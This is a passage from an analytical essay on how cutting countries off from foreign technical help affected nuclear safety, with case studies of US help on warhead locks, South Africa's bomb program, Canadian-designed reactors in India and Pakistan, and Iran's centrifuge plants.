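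However, trust among engineers did not protect the cooperation from politics. In 2013, after the two countries' experts had worked together for 20 years, a broader US-Russian agreement on securing weapons and nuclear material expired. Its replacement left out the Russian defense ministry, so all joint work with the ministry on warhead security ended.

### China asks for locks

China's contact with the American laboratories began much earlier than Russia's. A Chinese scientific delegation visited Los Alamos in July 1978. Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos until 1979, toured China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked him for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

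The visits continued anyway. In 1988 five scientists from China's weapons laboratory came to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. In 1990 a group from Los Alamos visited the test site and several weapons institutes. Hecker made two trips in 1994. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on weapon safety and security, and he recommended that Washington include the subject in a new program of exchanges between the laboratories.

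The State Department approved exchanges but limited them to nonproliferation and safeguards (methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material). Officials from six departments and agencies supervised the work. Most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to missile and nuclear programs in Pakistan and North Korea. American scientists hoped that work on safeguards would eventually build enough trust to discuss warheads. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. In 1999 the Cox Committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and China cut off contact with the laboratories.

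This history fits Ding's theory only in part. By 1994 Chinese and American scientists had been visiting each other for 16 years, far longer than the Americans had known the Russian laboratories. If earlier contact were enough, China should have received help first. But many of the Chinese exchanges were about basic physics, and the new program cut American weapons scientists off from the Chinese colleagues they had just met. Hecker writes that they could not follow up on the research they had discussed in October 1994. Complex help probably requires contact between engineers, but governments decide whether that contact can develop.

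Attempts to restart the exchanges failed because of a dispute over the wording of a letter, which could have been settled without revealing anything about warheads. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he favored resuming cooperation. The general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because the Cox report had convinced them otherwise.

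### Law, politics and fear of exposure

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not explain why Washington treated Russia and China differently. It bars the recognized nuclear powers from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and from helping countries outside that group make them. The treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear power if it tested a weapon before 1967. China tested one in 1964, so it had the same status under the treaty as Russia, which received American help in the 1990s.

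The legal argument is stronger for Pakistan, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1998 and is not recognized as a nuclear power by the treaty. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan PALs after the September 11, 2001, attacks but decided that the law prevented it. But a PAL does not obviously help a country make a bomb, and lawyers could perhaps have found a way if the president had wanted one.

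Political risk explains more of the Chinese case. Officials were already restricting the exchanges in the mid-1990s because they feared espionage, and after the Cox report Congress strongly discouraged contact. Washington told Moscow about PALs in years that included the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, so hostility alone was not the obstacle. But a government can describe a lock discreetly, while complex help requires years of visits to weapons laboratories, which opponents can easily portray as an opening for spies. The political risk of helping therefore depends partly on how complex the technology is, which makes it hard to separate Ding's explanation from the political one.

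A country may also refuse help because it fears what the helpers will learn or install. According to the same newspaper report, Pakistani officials suspected that American equipment in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". But Washington spent almost $100 million on other measures to secure Pakistan's weapons. Guards and detectors can protect a site without showing Americans how its warheads work, so under Ding's theory, this kind of help should survive distrust. China was less afraid of exposure, at least at first. It asked for locks and showed Americans its test site, though Washington turned down a Chinese request to see the American one.

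### Reasons to refuse

A government with safer weapons may be tempted to keep more of them ready to fire. A leader who worries about theft or accidents may store warheads in pieces, far from the missiles. With reliable locks and sensors, the same leader may feel able to give complete weapons to units in the field. If better devices halve the chance of an accident with each assembled weapon, but the army then keeps three times as many assembled, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

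This objection applied more to Pakistan than to Russia, which already kept many weapons on alert. Outside analysts generally believe that Pakistan has stored its warheads apart from its missiles. American locks might have removed one reason to keep them apart. But a crisis with India could also lead Pakistan to assemble its weapons, and without American help it would have to rely on whatever locks it had. It is hard to know which danger was greater.

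Safety work can also make weapons more effective. When Hecker visited in October 1994, Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer before a treaty banned testing. China exploded a device that same week. According to a history by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites, the test was meant to prove the main principles of a more advanced generation of warheads, which would later enable China to put several on one missile. China also used its last tests to improve safety. Because the two aims overlapped, an American who helped China make its weapons safer might also have helped it develop more advanced warheads.

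The overlap led to an open dispute over Russia in 1996. American companies had applied to sell fast computers to Russian nuclear laboratories, supposedly for environmental modeling and nuclear safety. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* explains that such machines can also simulate an exploding warhead. Engineers distinguish safety, which means a weapon will not explode by accident, from reliability, which means it will explode with its intended force. The US Energy Department had assured Congress that its cooperation with Russia did not include testing reliability.

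That September Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to the US energy secretary that the fastest of the computers, which was at least ten times faster than any machine then available in Russia, would "confirm the reliability" of Russian weapons. The letter also made two slower computers harder to approve. The Energy Department voted against both, although its own laboratories worked with the Russians on warhead safety. In October the White House told the Commerce Department not to approve the sales. Six years earlier Washington had allowed mainframe exports to the Soviet Union for reactor safety, but a computer in a weapons laboratory was harder to confine to one use. The government was willing to share experience with these laboratories, but not to let them have a powerful computer that they could use for other work without supervision.

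### Safety without American help

Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China had built its arsenal mainly to be reliable and kept it safe through strict handling rules. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that a weapon could produce a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive around its nuclear material went off at a single point. China also did not seem to use insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. Hecker's group inferred this from conversations, since no American had examined a Chinese warhead.

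China later found other ways to get some of what the United States had refused it. By 1994 the Americans thought Russia might have helped it with PALs. China claimed that its final nuclear test, in July 1996, demonstrated insensitive explosives in a warhead. The American refusal may have delayed such improvements but did not prevent them.

Refusal also gave China more reason to rely on Russia. The two countries' weapons institutes began working together in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. Russian publications describe extensive joint work on the science behind nuclear weapons, but hardly mention safety, security or the control of nuclear material, the subjects the Americans cared about most. Some of the work may have stayed secret, so the gap in the publications is only suggestive.

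The effect of contact is easier to see at China's civilian sites. At an institute near Beijing in 1994, Hecker found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent", which he blames on isolation and a lack of expertise. Over about 40 visits in the next 30 years, he saw them change dramatically. American cooperation continued for much of that time, but China also became far richer and was active in the IAEA. At the weapons laboratory in 1994, he saw nothing that contradicted its claim to a good safety record, but the laboratory appeared to regulate and inspect itself. Hecker believes that civilian experts later passed security methods on to the weapons sites, although he concedes that the Americans had lost direct contact and could not be sure how much those sites adopted.

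Less is known about Pakistan. Its officials say they have developed their own coded locks, but outsiders have not been able to check how well the locks work.

Nobody can show from accident records that the countries Washington helped became safer than the ones it refused. In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a history of the Russian exchanges, Hecker (2023) notes that nearly 25 years had passed without a serious accident in Russia's nuclear complex or the theft of a weapon. There is no public evidence of an accidental nuclear explosion in China or Pakistan either, and governments have good reason to hide smaller accidents. Even 25 years without a serious accident is weak evidence of low risk. A country with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year would have about a 78 percent chance of going 25 years without one. If the annual risk were twice as high, the chance would still be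 about 60 percent.

### South Africa builds alone

South Africa built nuclear weapons under a much broader embargo than the restrictions on safety devices that China and Pakistan faced. The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor in 1975. In November 1977 the UN Security Council announced an arms embargo, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and the state arms company, Armscor, took over the weapons program from the atomic energy agency soon afterward. South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh before President F. W. de Klerk ended the program.

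Armscor officials described strict safeguards in an account published by the Institute for Science and International Security. Each device was a simple type of bomb that fires one piece of uranium into another. The main danger was that the pieces would come together by accident, so engineers added a mechanical block. The first version did not work adequately, but later ones did. The engineers also studied how a device might fail in storage, during delivery or in an accident.

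Armscor kept each device in two halves and never let staff work on both at once. Both halves could leave the vault at the same time only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code. Staff weighed the uranium to a tenth of a gram at the start and end of each working day. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* adds that the devices would not arm until an aircraft had carried them to a certain altitude, a form of environmental sensing, and that Armscor followed American practice in storing nuclear and delivery components separately. South Africans could copy that storage rule even under an embargo that stopped shipments of parts.

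Armscor finished its first device in April 1982 but did not complete one that met its own specifications until August 1987. The delay came partly from its care and partly from secrecy, which forced Armscor to make many parts itself.

The atomic energy agency's record suggests that isolation does not explain this patience. The agency had built an earlier device under the same embargo, and Armscor's engineers judged that its design could not meet the safety, security and reliability standards they were developing. For a while that device was stored in an abandoned coal mine. The organization in charge had since changed from the agency, a civilian scientific body, to Armscor, whose engineers were used to making weapons for the armed forces to handle.

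South Africa's strategy also made strict rules easy to follow. Officials said they never intended to use the bombs in war. If the country faced defeat, they planned to reveal the bombs to Western governments or set one off underground, hoping to force the West to intervene. This plan left time to collect four parts of a code. A country that expected to fire within minutes of a warning would have found the same rules much harder to accept. The African National Congress, the main opposition to apartheid, doubted this account of the government's intentions, and many of its members believed the government would have used the bombs. Outsiders also could not test the safeguards on a complete weapon, because workers had removed and melted down all the weapons' uranium by September 1991, 18 months before de Klerk admitted the program had existed.

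South Africa's nuclear staff trained in Europe and the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, and the program later bought equipment abroad in violation of sanctions. South Africa is therefore a better example of what trained engineers can do after their country becomes isolated than of how a program would develop without any foreign knowledge.

Isolation made another part of the program more dangerous. South Africa had developed its own way of enriching uranium, partly to avoid international controls, according to SIPRI's *The Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). No other country chose to adopt the process, which carried small amounts of uranium gas through the plant in vast quantities of explosive hydrogen. Engineers took the danger seriously and installed emergency ventilation and seven tall stacks for burning off gas. There are no reports of a significant hydrogen explosion.

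Secrecy weakened other protections. The atomic energy agency machined uranium alloys for conventional weapons without telling higher authorities and kept no records of that kind of uranium. When Armscor began sending bomb uranium back to the agency at night, soldiers guarded the road. After local people noticed the soldiers and one demanded an explanation, Armscor stopped using guards.

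## India's and Pakistan's reactors after Canada withdrew its support

Canada sold CANDU nuclear power plants to India and Pakistan in the 1960s and stopped supporting them in the 1970s. CANDUs in Canada, Argentina and South Korea continued to run with Canadian support, so the isolated reactors can be compared with supported ones of the same type.

A CANDU reactor runs on natural uranium, which avoids the expense of enrichment. It can do this because it uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs very few neutrons. Heavy water is expensive, and in the reactor it slowly accumulates tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the body absorbs easily. A leak therefore costs money and exposes cleanup workers to tritium.

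In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had given it. According to Martin in *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*, an anti-nuclear campaigner's collection of documents, Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India and formally ended it in May 1976. Pakistan had not tested a nuclear device, but it refused to open its whole nuclear program to inspection. On December 23, 1976, Canada stopped supplying Pakistan with fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information, according to FAS's *Karachi / KANUPP*.

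Canada's withdrawal hurt Pakistan more than India. Canadian General Electric had built Pakistan's only power reactor, near Karachi, and almost all the manufactured equipment came from abroad. Canada had already given India the design information for its first CANDU reactor, at Rajasthan, free of charge, according to CCNR (1996). The Lok Sabha Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Plant Safety and Spent Fuel Management* (1994) reports that Indian content rose from about 55 percent at the first Rajasthan reactor to 75 percent at the second and roughly 90 percent at the next plant, near Madras. India had begun the Madras plant in 1967, so it was becoming self-reliant well before Canada left.

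Both countries also lost contact with other operators. In 1984 Canadian utilities and the state reactor company founded the CANDU Owners Group to share research and operating experience. India and Pakistan did not join until 1989.

### Karachi on its own

Pakistan first had to make its own fuel. It produced a test bundle in 1978 and began loading its own fuel in July 1980. Salim, Ahmed and Butt report in *Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP* that the first Pakistani fuel came out of the reactor successfully in May 1984. The core was not entirely Pakistani-made until August 1990. Because Pakistan was making its own fuel, the IAEA could no longer be sure that the country was not diverting spent fuel, which contains plutonium. The agency announced this in 1981, and it took until 1983 to agree on enough extra monitoring.

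The plant's staff also had to replace what the supplier would normally have provided. They set up workshops for precision parts, a computer division and a training center, and spent 15 person-years rewriting the software that controlled the reactor. When the jaws of the refueling machine cracked in 1988, Pakistan's regulator kept the plant shut until engineers had made and tested new ones. In the review *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*, Hussain, a member of the plant's staff, calls the embargo "a blessing in disguise" because it forced Pakistan to develop these skills.

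The same review attributes most of the plant's trouble to the lack of supplier support. The reactor stopped 280 times in 23 years, far more often than Canadian plants, because staff could not replace many essential parts on schedule. Mian (2000), in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*, quotes a trade journal's finding that many aging problems came to light "through catastrophic failure". Isolation can reduce safety directly in this way, because an operator who cannot get a spare part has to keep using the old one and may not learn that it has worn out until it breaks.

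The reactor's output closely followed the changes in contact. Energy availability is the electricity a plant could supply as a percentage of what it would supply at full power all year. In the yearly figures Mian reprints, it averaged 43 percent from 1973 to 1976, 19 percent from 1977 to 1988, and 38 percent from 1990 to 1997, after contact had partly resumed. Hussain's higher lifetime figure, 55.9 percent, counts the time the plant was available at any power. But low output does not prove carelessness. Karachi's small grid often could not take full power, and from 1989 to 1993 the regulator limited the reactor to about 60 percent of full power because of a damaged fuel channel, one of the tubes that hold the fuel.

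Radiation doses are weaker evidence that isolation harmed safety. The average worker received 5.7 millisieverts (mSv) a year from 1973 to 1976 and 4.0 mSv a year from 1977 to 1988, compared with a typical limit of 50. But output fell by more than half, so workers absorbed more radiation per unit of electricity unless the plant also cut its staff sharply. The worst known tritium exposures came in the plant's first five years, when 64 workers took in at least twice the permitted amount. The plant had Canadian support for most of that period.

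Leaks are stronger evidence of poor condition. Karachi lost about 3 percent of its heavy water each year, while CANDUs in Western countries typically lost about 1 percent. Early in 1989 it spilled 40 tons, almost a third of its heavy water, and shut down for several months. Hussain attributes one large, undated spill to a rubber gasket that had turned brittle. The valve had only one gasket, although current practice was to fit two. Hussain also writes that radioactive releases always stayed below 3 percent of the limit, but a chart in the same review shows one of more than 17 percent in 1989.

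### Partial readmission

In 1989 Karachi joined the owners' group and WANO. It had never been entirely cut off, since an IAEA team had inspected it in 1985, but now its staff could and did ask other operators for reports. The owners' group sent Pakistan 92 reports in 1991, compared with 38 for South Korea and 20 for India.

In May 1990 Canada agreed to help with safety work that the IAEA recommended. Canadian specialists checked the Karachi reactor's main pipes in 1992 and found them in excellent condition. In 1993 they helped remove the damaged fuel channel, which had sagged by 49 millimeters, and inspected seven others. They traced the fault to a leaky joint in that one channel, so the reactor could run without the channel. Canadian operators had already found and repaired similar sagging at their own plants, which is the kind of experience Karachi's operators had lacked. In November 1994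 WANO sent 20 experts for a two-week peer review.

Outsiders could also be blunter than the plant's own managers. After reading an IAEA report on the Karachi reactor in 1992, the head of Canada's nuclear regulator advised the Canadian government that continued operation was "imprudent". Pakistan kept the reactor running. Closing it would have cost about twice as much as the safety project, and Pakistan had no other power reactor at the time.

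Canada's limits on its help were hard to apply sensibly. Canada would not help replace worn parts of the refueling machine because it did not consider this a safety matter, although the machine holds back the reactor's pressurized coolant whenever it is attached. In its 1994–95 report, the owners' group complained that Canadian export restrictions on India and Pakistan were making it harder for plants to share information.

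Martin opposed even this limited help. Without it, he argued, Pakistan would almost certainly have had to close Karachi, and India would probably have had to close both Rajasthan reactors. If he was right, refusing to help would have lowered the total hazard, because a closed reactor cannot melt down. But Pakistan had already run Karachi for 12 years without Canadian help, and Indian officials said in 1995 that they would replace Rajasthan's aging tubes themselves if necessary. Karachi did not close until August 1, 2021, according to PAEC, Pakistan's atomic energy commission.

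### Reactors that kept Canadian support

Mian compares the output of CANDUs and their Indian descendants up to the end of 1997:

| Reactor | First chain reaction | Lifetime energy availability |
|---|---|---|
| Karachi, Pakistan | 1971 | 28.6% |
| Rajasthan 1, India | 1972 | 23.1% |
| Pickering 1, Canada | 1971 | 63.2% |
| Pickering 2, Canada | 1971 | 60.6% |
| Madras 1, India | 1983 | 55.2% |
| Madras 2, India | 1985 | 57.4% |
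| Wolsong 1, South Korea | 1982 | 84.6% |
| Embalse, Argentina | 1983 | 85.9% |

The two Pickering reactors are the best match for Karachi because they started in the same year. They produced more than twice as much electricity for their size as Karachi did. South Korea and Argentina had not designed the CANDU, but both did better with it than India did with its own version at Madras, which suggests that a country didn't have to be a rich nuclear power to run one well.

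Isolation cannot explain the whole gap. Rajasthan 1 had a cracked end shield, a major part of the reactor's structure, and India eventually cut the reactor's rated power by half. Indian plants also had fragile turbines, which were not Canadian, and were connected to unstable grids. The only reactors in the world with lifetime figures below 30 percent were Karachi, Rajasthan 1 and Browns Ferry 1 in the United States. These figures measure output rather than safety, and a plant can raise its output by postponing repairs.

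### The turbine fire at Narora

India's most serious reactor accident happened at Narora, in the north, where engineers had adapted the Canadian design. At about 3:30 a.m. on March 31, 1993, two blades broke off a turbine in the first unit and struck others. The unbalanced turbine shook violently, tearing bearings loose and breaking pipes that carried hydrogen for cooling the generator. The hydrogen caught fire, followed by leaking oil. The flames reached four sets of power cables, and the whole unit lost electricity.

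Ramana and Kumar (2010), in *Safety First?*, describe what followed. Operators shut down the reactor within 39 seconds, but smoke drove them out of the control room about ten minutes after the blades broke. They could not return for close to 13 hours, and the emergency control room had no power, so nobody could read the reactor's instruments. Fuel goes on producing heat after a shutdown and can melt if nothing cools it. The operators started diesel firefighting pumps to supply cooling water. Some climbed to the top of the building with battery-powered lamps and opened valves by hand to release boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the core. Nearly four hours into the accident, both working pumps stopped for reasons nobody has established, and a third was out of service for maintenance. Power came back after 17 hours.

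No radioactivity escaped. The parliamentary committee praised the operators and concluded that the cooling had worked as designed. When the pumps lost power, heavy water kept circulating by natural convection, which engineers had tested before the plant opened. A. Gopalakrishnan, who chaired India's nuclear regulator from 1993 to 1996, thought that the core could have partly melted. The state-owned operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation, denied that it had come close to doing so.

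The turbine blades broke from metal fatigue. Small rods laced them together to keep them from vibrating at a dangerous frequency. Nuclear Engineering International's *Dealing with turbine blade failures in India* reports that investigators found rods missing from surviving blades after the fire, and that tests showed a blade without its rod could resonate at normal running speed. Inspectors had noticed one missing rod in this turbine in July 1991. In December 1992, three months before the fire, they found 30 missing or broken rods in the turbine of Narora's second unit.

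A warning had also come from abroad. The Indian company BHEL had built the turbine to a design by the British company GEC, which found small cracks in the blades of similar turbines elsewhere and told its customers. Ramana and Kumar date the message to 1989, although they attribute it to the American company General Electric. Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999) printed both sides of the later dispute. Both accept that GEC's advice reached India before the fire, but they disagree about how urgent it was.

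The Nuclear Power Corporation argued in its defense that GEC had recommended a first inspection after 20,000 hours of operation, and the blades failed after only 16,000. It blamed wide swings in the electricity grid's frequency, which it could not control. Gopalakrishnan replied that GEC's figure was based on low vibration, and that anyone who knew the Indian grid should have expected the blades to fail sooner. He wrote that BHEL had realized this and advised replacing the blades, but that nobody acted. He told Outlook that BHEL had passed on GEC's corrected designs a couple of years before the fire. The corporation did not mention BHEL's advice in its letter to Frontline.

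Even on the corporation's account, the warning reached India despite its isolation. Canada's cut-off had not ended India's dealings with GEC, which was testing a Rajasthan turbine rotor in Britain in 1976. Closer contact might still have helped, because the assumption behind the number of hours was easier to miss than the number itself. But if Gopalakrishnan is right about BHEL, an Indian company had understood and explained the assumption, and the operator ignored the explanation.

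The fire did so much damage because all four sets of backup power cables ran through the same duct, with no fire-resistant barrier between them. American regulators had required changes after a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, and other countries had followed well before Narora started up in 1989. India had its own warning in 1985, when a fire spread along cable trays at Rajasthan and disabled four pumps. India could have separated its cables without an export license from a foreign government.

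Turbine fires also happened in countries that had not been cut off from foreign nuclear support. In July 1993 the Indian government gave Parliament a list of nuclear plants that had experienced them in the United States, Spain, Canada and Taiwan (Lok Sabha, 1993). After the fire at Narora, India modified the turbine blades at its other plants and began to separate its cables.

### Leaks, doses and India's regulator

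India's heavy-water leaks are a better test of whether it learned from its own accidents. In March 1999, a plug slipped out of a coolant channel at Madras while staff were trying out an inspection device from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory. Gopalakrishnan put the spill at about 14 tons of heavy water, which 42 workers reportedly cleaned up. Ramana estimated that they received at least 6 mSv an hour, enough to exceed India's annual limit of 30 mSv in just over five hours. Workers' representatives later revealed that seven could no longer work in radioactive areas.

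The regulator recommended changes to the device and to the training of its users. In April 2003 six tons leaked at Narora while staff were using the same device. Foreign inspection tools might have been more reliable, so isolation may have contributed to the first leak. It is a weaker explanation for the second, which happened after the regulator had recommended the changes.

The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), which India created in 1983, was poorly placed to insist on improvements. It reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman always headed the Department of Atomic Energy, which was responsible for the reactors. The department also funded the AERB, and according to Gopalakrishnan, 95 percent of the members of the AERB's safety evaluation committees were on the department's payroll. The AERB acknowledges in its history that, before it existed, a committee set up by Narora's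 own builders had reviewed the plant's design.

In 1994 about 130 tons of concrete fell from the inner dome of a reactor under construction at Kaiga, in southern India. Gopalakrishnan appointed independent experts to investigate. He says the commission's chairman wanted them withdrawn and the matter left to the operator's own committee. The following year he compiled a list of about 130 unresolved safety problems, some of which the department had identified as early as 1979. The Nuclear Power Corporation answered in 1999 that 95 of them concerned its plants and that it had dealt with 78. Gopalakrishnan took part in these disputes, but the regulator's chain of command is documented.

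The weapons program made independent oversight even harder. India Environment Portal's *We are confusing national pride with nuclear safety* reports that Gopalakrishnan suspected the prime minister's office would not confront the department over reactor safety because its scientists were also making the bomb. *Undermining Nuclear Safety* (Gopalakrishnan, 2000) reports that in April 2000, two years after India's next nuclear tests, the department removed the Bhabha center from the AERB's oversight and let the center's director set up an internal safety committee. Three years later, six workers received high doses at a reprocessing plant run by the center, in an area that had no radiation monitors.

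### Self-reliance and the 2008 reopening

The Indian establishment believed that isolation had made India's engineers more capable. The Nuclear Power Corporation pointed out that its engineers had replaced the coolant tubes at Rajasthan 2, built robots to inspect old reactors and joined international teams that reviewed plants in other countries. Its reactors' output rose from 60 percent of capacity in 1995–96 to 75 percent in 1998–99. Gopalakrishnan objected that the corporation inflated such figures by measuring output against reduced power ratings. He also noted that it had asked Canada for help with the Rajasthan tubes in 1994, which suggests it did not see working alone as an advantage.

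India learned to build and repair reactors, but isolation may not have been the reason, since Indian companies were taking over the work before 1974. South Korea's record also shows that a country could run a CANDU well without being forced to manage alone. India's skill at making parts also did not give anyone at Narora the authority to stop a turbine.

Critics think that isolation and secrecy reinforced each other. The corporation's 1999 letter is some evidence for this. In it, the corporation accused "vested interests" abroad of belittling India's self-reliant achievements and complained that Gopalakrishnan had helped them. Foreign restrictions made that accusation more believable, so a safety complaint from an Indian engineer could look like disloyalty. But officials also had a weapons program to protect, so they would have had reasons for secrecy even without the restrictions.

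The clearest harm from refusing help may have come at Tarapur, a plant near Mumbai with two American reactors from the 1960s. In 1994 India asked the United States, which refused, for help inspecting them. Gopalakrishnan warned American officials that they would be morally responsible if an accident followed. They answered that India could shut the reactors down. India kept them running, and Gopalakrishnan believed India's own inspections covered at most half of the places inspectors could reach. The corporation insisted its robotic inspections had shown the reactors were safe.

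In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, exempted India from its ban on trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. Canada and India signed a cooperation agreement in June 2010, and a later arrangement allowed Canadian exports only to Indian plants under IAEA safeguards, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission finalizes co-operation agreement with India*. Pakistan received no exemption and bought its newer reactors from China.

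The 2008 reopening is a poor test of how contact affects safety, because much of the contact had already resumed. Canadian operators spent a week at Rajasthan in 1993, and Canadian specialists visited Narora in 1995. The reopening mainly restored trade in fuel and equipment, and it did not make the regulator, the AERB, independent. In November 2009, tritium entered the bodies of workers at Kaiga, and two of them were expected to exceed the annual dose limit. When Ramana and Kumar wrote about the incident in 2010, the AERB still reported to a commission headed by the chief of the department whose plants it inspected.

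## Iran's enrichment plants and the Bushehr reactor

Other countries have treated Iran's power reactor and its uranium enrichment plants very differently. Russia completed the reactor, the only one working in Iran, at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf, and helped to run it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has said the plant was never under sanctions (Iran International, *Bushehr nuclear plant concerns only Iran and Russia, Lavrov says*, 2026). The enrichment plants faced bans on parts, then sabotage, then bombing.

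The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) is in charge of both the enrichment plants and the Bushehr reactor, so Iran's economy and political system cannot by themselves explain differences between them. Their purposes might, because the owners of a reactor that generates electricity have less to hide than the owners of a plant that could make material for a bomb.

### What can go wrong in a centrifuge plant

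Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily. Power reactors like Bushehr's need a little under 5 percent and bombs about 90 percent. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in a centrifuge. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall of the spinning tube, or rotor, and a pipe draws off the gas that is richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many in a cascade, each feeding the next. Most of Iran's early cascades had 164 centrifuges.

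Longer and faster rotors separate the gas better, but they shake violently as they pass through certain speeds. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* explains that designers join rotor sections with flexible bellows, and that both the sections and the bellows must be strong and light. Iran also tested short machines that stay below those speeds. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, these enrich less effectively but are less likely to break apart.

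A centrifuge crash destroys the machine and may damage others nearby. The greater danger to workers is the uranium hexafluoride gas, which reacts with moisture to form hydrogen fluoride, a poison that burns the lungs. If too much enriched uranium collects in one place, it can also start a chain reaction, though this would mainly harm people close by. An enrichment plant has no reactor core that must be cooled after a shutdown, so it cannot melt down and spread fallout across borders as Chernobyl did. A high breakage rate is therefore evidence of poor parts or assembly, but a poor measure of the danger to neighboring countries.

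### Breakage under the parts bans

Iran's centrifuges broke often. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* puts the normal failure rate of the IR-1, the country's basic model, at about 10 percent a year. In 2020 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that tracks Iran's program, cited IAEA reports showing that the more advanced models were breaking at 20 percent a year. The rate in Russia and Europe was under 1 percent, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because Iran was still developing its advanced models, while the Russian and European plants ran mature ones.

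The bans on parts explain some of the breakage. Centrifuge makers use maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, for the caps at the ends of a rotor. Iran Times reported that the Institute for Science and International Security had found Iran trying to use aluminum caps instead. Aluminum is weaker, so the change made sense only if the steel was scarce. Iran had also failed repeatedly to buy high-quality carbon fiber abroad. The institute's *Update on Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* says that Iran tried making bellows from carbon fiber for two advanced models, and that many of these machines broke. By 2021 Iran was apparently returning to metal bellows, which were probably maraging steel, according to Burkhard and Albright's *Further Indications of Iran’s Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*.

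But the IR-1 was also a fragile machine. It is a copy of a Pakistani centrifuge, which was based on a Dutch model that also broke excessively. Even with unlimited access to foreign steel, Iran would probably have lost many IR-1s.

Iranian engineers did become more careful about manufacturing. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, a former head of the AEOI, recalled that machines kept breaking in the program's early days. In La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges*, he says a study traced the problem to microbes that technicians' hands had left on the parts during assembly. A 2021 AEOI video described an assembly center with separate units for balancing rotors and checking quality, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022). Like the staff at Karachi, the Iranians had learned skills that a supplier would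 normally have provided.

It is less clear how much these efforts achieved. In 2014 each IR-1 centrifuge at the newer Fordow plant did about a fifth more enrichment work than one at Natanz, the main site. Either better assembly or the way operators ran the machines could explain the difference. The advanced models were still breaking at a rate of 20 percent a year in 2020. The engineers' aim was to produce more enriched uranium, so although cleaner assembly also makes crashes rarer, it is not evidence that managers would have put safety ahead of output.

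Iran's enrichment program also grew despite its unreliable machines. Dawn reported in 2011 that Iran was producing more enriched uranium even as its IR-1s faltered, because it kept adding machines. By May 2014 it had installed more than 18,000 IR-1s, about twice as many as it was running. The institute later warned that Iran could cite its high breakage rate as a reason to build a far larger number of advanced machines.

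### Sabotage, assassinations and secrecy

In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz out of service. The likely cause was Stuxnet, a computer virus that infected Iranian companies working on the plant's control systems. It tampered with the devices that set the motors' speed, and the centrifuges spun too fast and destroyed themselves.

Frequent routine breakdowns would have made such an attack harder to recognize. A plant with 9,000 machines, about as many as Iran was running in 2013, would lose 900 a year at a failure rate of 10 percent. At the rate in Russia and Europe, it would lose fewer than 90, so another 1,000 failures would stand out immediately.

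Sabotage also gave Iran a reason to conceal the causes of accidents. In July 2020 a major explosion at Natanz damaged a building used for making centrifuges, and the AEOI would not confirm the cause "because of security concerns". Any saboteurs could have learned from an explanation how much they had achieved. But if the explosion was an industrial accident, withholding the cause prevented people who handle similar materials elsewhere from learning from it.

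Attacks on scientists made Iran more wary of inspectors. In May 2011 the head of the AEOI, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who had survived a bombing six months earlier, wrote to the IAEA that UN sanctions had paved the way for the assassination of Iranian scientists. Al Defaiya's *Iran Rebuffs IAEA over Nuclear Probe* (2011) reports that the same letter gave no sign he would meet the agency's demands for information about possible weapons work. VOA's *Iran Ratifies Ban on Access to Military Sites, Scientists* reports that in 2015 Iran adopted a law barring foreign access to both. The threat of attack also affected where Iran enriched uranium. In 2011 the AEOI said security required it to move the sensitive part of its enrichment work underground.

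But Iran was secretive long before any of these attacks. In 2003 the IAEA concluded that Iran had systematically concealed nuclear work for 22 years. Iran declared Natanz only after a dissident group exposed it in 2002, four years before the first UN sanctions on the program. Sanctions and sabotage cannot have caused that concealment, though they gave Iran new reasons to continue it.

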